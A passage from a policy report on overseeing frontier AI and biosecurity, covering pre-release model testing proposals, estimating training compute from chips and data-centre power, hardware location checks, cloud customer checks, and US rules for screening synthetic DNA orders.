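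*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to evaluate powerful models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Anthropic proposed a system like the one for approving aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. After the June letter, Anthropic repeated that officials should have this power, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

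Khan points out that OpenAI's version is limited by CAISI's capacity. Suppose, with invented figures, that CAISI has three teams and a thorough test takes one team 20 days. In a 30-day window, the teams can complete about four tests. If developers submit six models at once, CAISI must either leave two untested or cut each test to 15 days. Developers could submit their models together and wait for the deadline to pass, avoiding thorough tests without refusing them.

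Anthropic's version avoids that problem, but it could let a slow or hostile office keep a safe model off the market indefinitely. Congress could set a deadline, let CAISI extend it once by giving written reasons, and allow a quick appeal to a court. It would also have to fund enough testers to make extensions rare. Khan notes that experts have no agreed way to measure whether developers could lose control of a model, or how far AI is speeding up its own development, so a law that required models to pass a test of either would leave CAISI to devise the test.

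## Monitoring chips, data centres and DNA orders

Governments can learn about private research by monitoring what developers have to buy, even when a company turns away testers. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, and most biologists who need a new gene order it from a supplier. In 2023, Matheny asked the Senate to consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes. Monitoring purchases suits AI chips better than DNA, but by late 2026 the US government had written more extensive rules for DNA orders than for the use of chips in the United States.

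Monitoring an input works best when few companies sell it, officials can measure how much a buyer has, and the buyer has no easy substitute. AI chips come close to meeting all three conditions. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that a few companies control the supply chain, with Nvidia leading in design and Taiwan's TSMC in manufacturing. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end AI chips, so rules for them need hardly affect the rest of the computer industry.

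Synthetic DNA is much less suited to monitoring than chips and data centres are, because hundreds of companies sell it, some laboratories can make their own, and the danger of an order depends on its sequence rather than the amount ordered.

### Calculating what a site could train

Someone who knows the hardware can estimate the size of a training run without seeing the model:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

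Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds):

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

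That is three times the threshold in the California and New York laws. An outsider would have to guess the utilisation and the length of the run. If utilisation were between 30 and 50 percent and the run lasted between 60 and 120 days, the total would fall between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 5.2 × 10²⁶. An official could be fairly confident that such a run crossed the threshold, but could not use the estimate to rank two similar developers.

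The formula also helps rule sites out. With 10,000 of the same chips, the company would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

### What satellites and power data show

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Cooling equipment is an especially useful clue because nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, and analysts can count the fans and cooling units outside. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) put the largest operating site, xAI's Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts of IT power, which excludes the power used for cooling.

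If each chip, with its share of the servers and network, uses between 1.4 and 2 kilowatts, a site of that size could run roughly 470,000 to 680,000 chips. Even at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, which the newest chips exceed, they could perform at least 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in the 90-day run above. Analysts can also watch a site for months during construction, so they often know about this capacity before the company has it.

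Thermal images can contradict what officials have been told about a data centre. In 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the gas turbines at xAI's first data centre in Memphis, published thermal images that showed at least 33 of 35 turbines giving off heat. The city's mayor had said the company was using only 15.

Detailed electricity meter readings might also let an official tell whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use swings up and down. In 2025, engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described these swings as a danger to the grid and proposed ways to smooth them, including batteries. If a company smoothed its demand, even for ordinary engineering reasons, the official could no longer use the readings to identify training.

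None of this identifies the model, because the same chips can train a chatbot or a hacking tool, or run a model that answers customers' questions, and the owner may rent them to another developer. A company that halts a training run can use the chips for other work, so the site may look just as busy. Satellites are least useful for detecting internal deployment, which may need only a few of the chips.

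### Customer checks by cloud providers

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider has a record of who is paying, which chips the developer uses and for how long. The provider can therefore estimate training compute without reading the developer's data. But it may not know who controls a shell company, or whether a developer has split a large run between several providers.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks. The rule would not have covered American customers. It was based partly on Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked a year later, and the department does not appear to have issued a final version.

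For now, providers have to work out their duties from export law. Commerce warned in May 2025 that a provider might need a licence if it knew a Chinese customer would use its chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowledge, which gives providers a reason to ask questions, but Commerce did not prescribe a standard check. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which would let Commerce control remote use of restricted chips as it controls their export, but the bill does not appear to have become law.

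### Rules on where chips go

US export controls restrict which countries can receive advanced chips, and exporters must keep records of their sales. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a broader rule that limited chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, two days before companies had to comply. No general federal law requires companies to register the AI chips they use in the United States.

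Sales records become less useful once a buyer resells or smuggles the chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence of large-scale diversion to countries under export controls. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in both chambers in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to include a way to check their location. The bill does not appear to have become law, but Nvidia developed optional location software for its customers later that year.

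One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it replies to a trusted server. The server sends a challenge that only that chip can answer, because the answer requires a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the reply must have come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make the signal travel faster. The method fails if someone extracts the key and answers from elsewhere.

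### Verification inside the hardware

O'Gara and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a workshop in August 2024, describe hardware that could show what a chip is doing, which a location check does not. A secure part of the chip would measure the chip's work and sign a report, so a developer could prove how much compute it had used without handing over the model. Encrypted connections could confirm how many chips were working together. Under a licensing system, a chip would stop working unless it had a valid permit.

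They think such features might reduce the need for export controls. American officials who could reliably see where chips in a third country were, for example, would have less reason to block sales there. But they accept that officials might need extremely high confidence before relaxing any controls. The owner holds the chip and may be a government with the skill to tamper with it.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded how close several of these methods were to practical use. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, and "low" means the method has no working prototype.

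| Method | What officials would learn | Readiness, according to Barnett and colleagues | US legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking shipments through suppliers | Who bought how many chips | High | Export licences and records, but no general duty for domestic sales |
| Inspecting data centres | How many chips a site holds | High | No general inspection power |
| Checking cloud customers | Who rents chips, and how many | Not graded | Proposed in 2024, apparently never finished |
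| Location checks in hardware | Roughly where a chip is | Low | Proposed in Congress |
| Monitoring work through hardware | How much training a chip has done | Low | No requirement |

The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI, so they had reason to hope the hardware was closer to ready. Their grade for location checks predates Nvidia's software, though software is easier to defeat than a secure feature of the chip. Officials could start with the two methods the authors graded high, which need legal authority more than new technology.

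O'Gara and colleagues also warn that badly designed hardware could help governments spy on citizens, suppress legitimate activity and expose companies' trade secrets. They want limits on who can see the information and how it is used. Foreign buyers share these worries. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip, and the company replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches.

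The licensing feature deserves the most caution. In June 2026, US officials ordered two models off the market by letter, but Anthropic had to carry out the order itself. A government that issued permits for chips could stop a developer's work directly. Hardware that only signed a usage total for the owner to send to a regulator would provide most of the information without giving officials that power.

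### How suppliers screen DNA orders

A DNA supplier can check an order for dangerous sequences because the customer has to send the sequence. Software compares each order with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. A stretch of 50 DNA letters has 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences, so an exact match is very unlikely to occur by chance. However, a match does not prove that the ordered sequence is dangerous, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives. The US framework of 2024 let suppliers exempt matching sequences that posed no known risk, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

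When the software flags an order, the supplier checks who the customer is and why they want the sequence. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a virus. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate of £0.95 per order for this second check on orders longer than 200 letters. That is a little over 1 percent of the price of a $100 gene, but suppliers that pay for the check compete with others that don't, and the paper names cost as a major barrier to wider screening.

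If the supplier is not satisfied, it should refuse the order and, where appropriate, report it. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* describes a division of labour in which companies look for suspicious orders and governments investigate the people behind them. The police can compare reports from several suppliers, each of which sees only its own customers. Records also let investigators trace an order long after the DNA has been shipped.

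### From voluntary advice to the policy of 2026

Scientists built poliovirus from chemically made DNA in 2002. The US government first issued guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, as voluntary best practice, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In April 2024, the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for life-science research, which meant that funded laboratories would have to buy from suppliers that screened.

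The first stage of that framework was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. They published the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same |
| Shortest sequence to screen | 200 letters, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 letters |
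| Who confirms that the screening works | Mainly the supplier itself | NIST |
| Who reports suspicious orders | Suppliers | Suppliers and the services that screen for them |
| Benchtop machines, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory | Rules on their sale | Rules on their sale, and new machines must refuse jobs that an approved screener has not authorised |
| Timetable | Two stages, from April 2025 | In stages until October 2027 |

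The biggest improvement is that suppliers will be tested instead of certifying themselves. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, NIST will try to fool suppliers and their screening software, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. Laboratories face the same penalties as under the July policy on high-risk research, and NTI adds that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

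NIST may not be able to do all this, because its duties under the policy depend on available funding. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a report in *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that the money would arrive in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought that its minimum length left room for evasion. The policy also leaves out machines that laboratories already own. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace these machines but does not require it.

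### Binding law and the share of the market covered

Like the rules on high-risk research, the 2026 policy does not cover the roughly one quarter of American pathogen research that has no federal funding. It also does not bind suppliers that sell only to private customers. Many suppliers will probably screen every customer because running two systems is awkward, but no general federal law requires them to.

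Both chambers of Congress have bipartisan bills on gene synthesis screening. *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), from Senator Tom Cotton's office, says the Senate version would require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, whoever pays for the research. The Commerce Department would write the rules. In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), researchers, security experts and former White House officials called in June for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole US market.

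Congress has passed neither bill, and both will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027. NTI wants their sponsors to merge them and try again early in the new session.

The strongest existing rules abroad are export controls. In more than 50 countries, these require suppliers to recognise certain sequences, but a regulator usually penalises a supplier only after finding that it exported dangerous DNA without a licence. Britain, the EU and New Zealand are developing their own screening policies. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) argue in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread screening further because foreign suppliers want access to American customers.

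A few companies sell most synthetic DNA, so screening can cover most of the market even if few suppliers do it. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium's 36 member companies, which commit to screening, have about 80 percent of the global market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify.

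The market share of companies that screen shows how many ordinary orders are screened, but the number of companies that screen matters more when someone is looking for a supplier that does not. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) set a goal that more than 80 percent of companies, rather than companies making up 80 percent of sales, will screen by 2030. If there were 700 suppliers, more than 560 would have to screen.

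They also want to keep bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through. The government's public list will make that harder, since it will help honest buyers find suppliers but also let anyone see which companies aren't on it. A law covering all suppliers would largely remove this problem inside the United States.

### How new methods weaken each check

Chip monitoring becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies that range to the run of 100,000 chips, assuming the same length and type of chip.

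| | If the need falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed now | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| After one year | 33,000 | 1,700 |
| After two years | 11,000 | 28 |

After two years, officials could still look for medium-sized data centres in the first case, but would be looking for a few servers in the second. The true rate matters for policy, and nobody has measured it well enough to tell which case is right.

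Better algorithms also help the largest developers, who can apply them to far more chips. A dangerous new ability is therefore likely to appear first at a large, visible site. A group with a hundredth of the leader's chips would need about four years to catch up at the slower rate, or about thirteen months at the faster rate. A government that watched the leaders closely could use that time to prepare defences, even if it could not watch everyone who followed.

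Distributed training could be harder to detect. If a developer spread the 100,000 chips over ten sites, each would need around 14 megawatts at the lower power figure used above, which is ordinary for a data centre. The sites would have to exchange a lot of data, so Barnett suggests that internet providers might look for unusual traffic, though a skilled developer might disguise it. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it run for longer, and a threshold based on training compute does not account for this.

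New chips are easier to track than chips already sold, because only a few factories can make them. That is a reason to record sales now, before buyers resell the chips. The records would also help officials check what companies tell them. If a developer reported a small training run but owned a site with fifty times the capacity it needed, a regulator would know to ask what the rest was used for.

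Falling prices and new technology could both weaken DNA screening. If the price of a gene fell from $100 to $10, a £0.95 customer check would rise from just over 1 percent of the price to about 12 percent, so suppliers would have more to gain by skipping it. Benchtop machines let users make DNA without ordering it from a supplier, so screening depends on the machine checking each job. AI tools may also help people disguise what a sequence does, so screening databases and software need regular updates.

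Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian's organisation, Sentinel Bio, funds work on screening and has reason to defend it. But the three concede that checks on gene-length orders are no longer enough on their own, because biologists have become better at assembling long sequences from short ones. They knew of nobody working full time on securing benchtop machines. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on other suppliers, including contract laboratories and sellers of live pathogens, and wants better ways to pass warnings to the police.

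That broader approach would have been more useful at Reedley, where Zhu's company bought some of its pathogens from established laboratories. DNA screening would not have stopped those purchases. Screening can still make misuse harder for people who lack the skill to evade it, and it leaves records that officials can check against a laboratory's account of its work.
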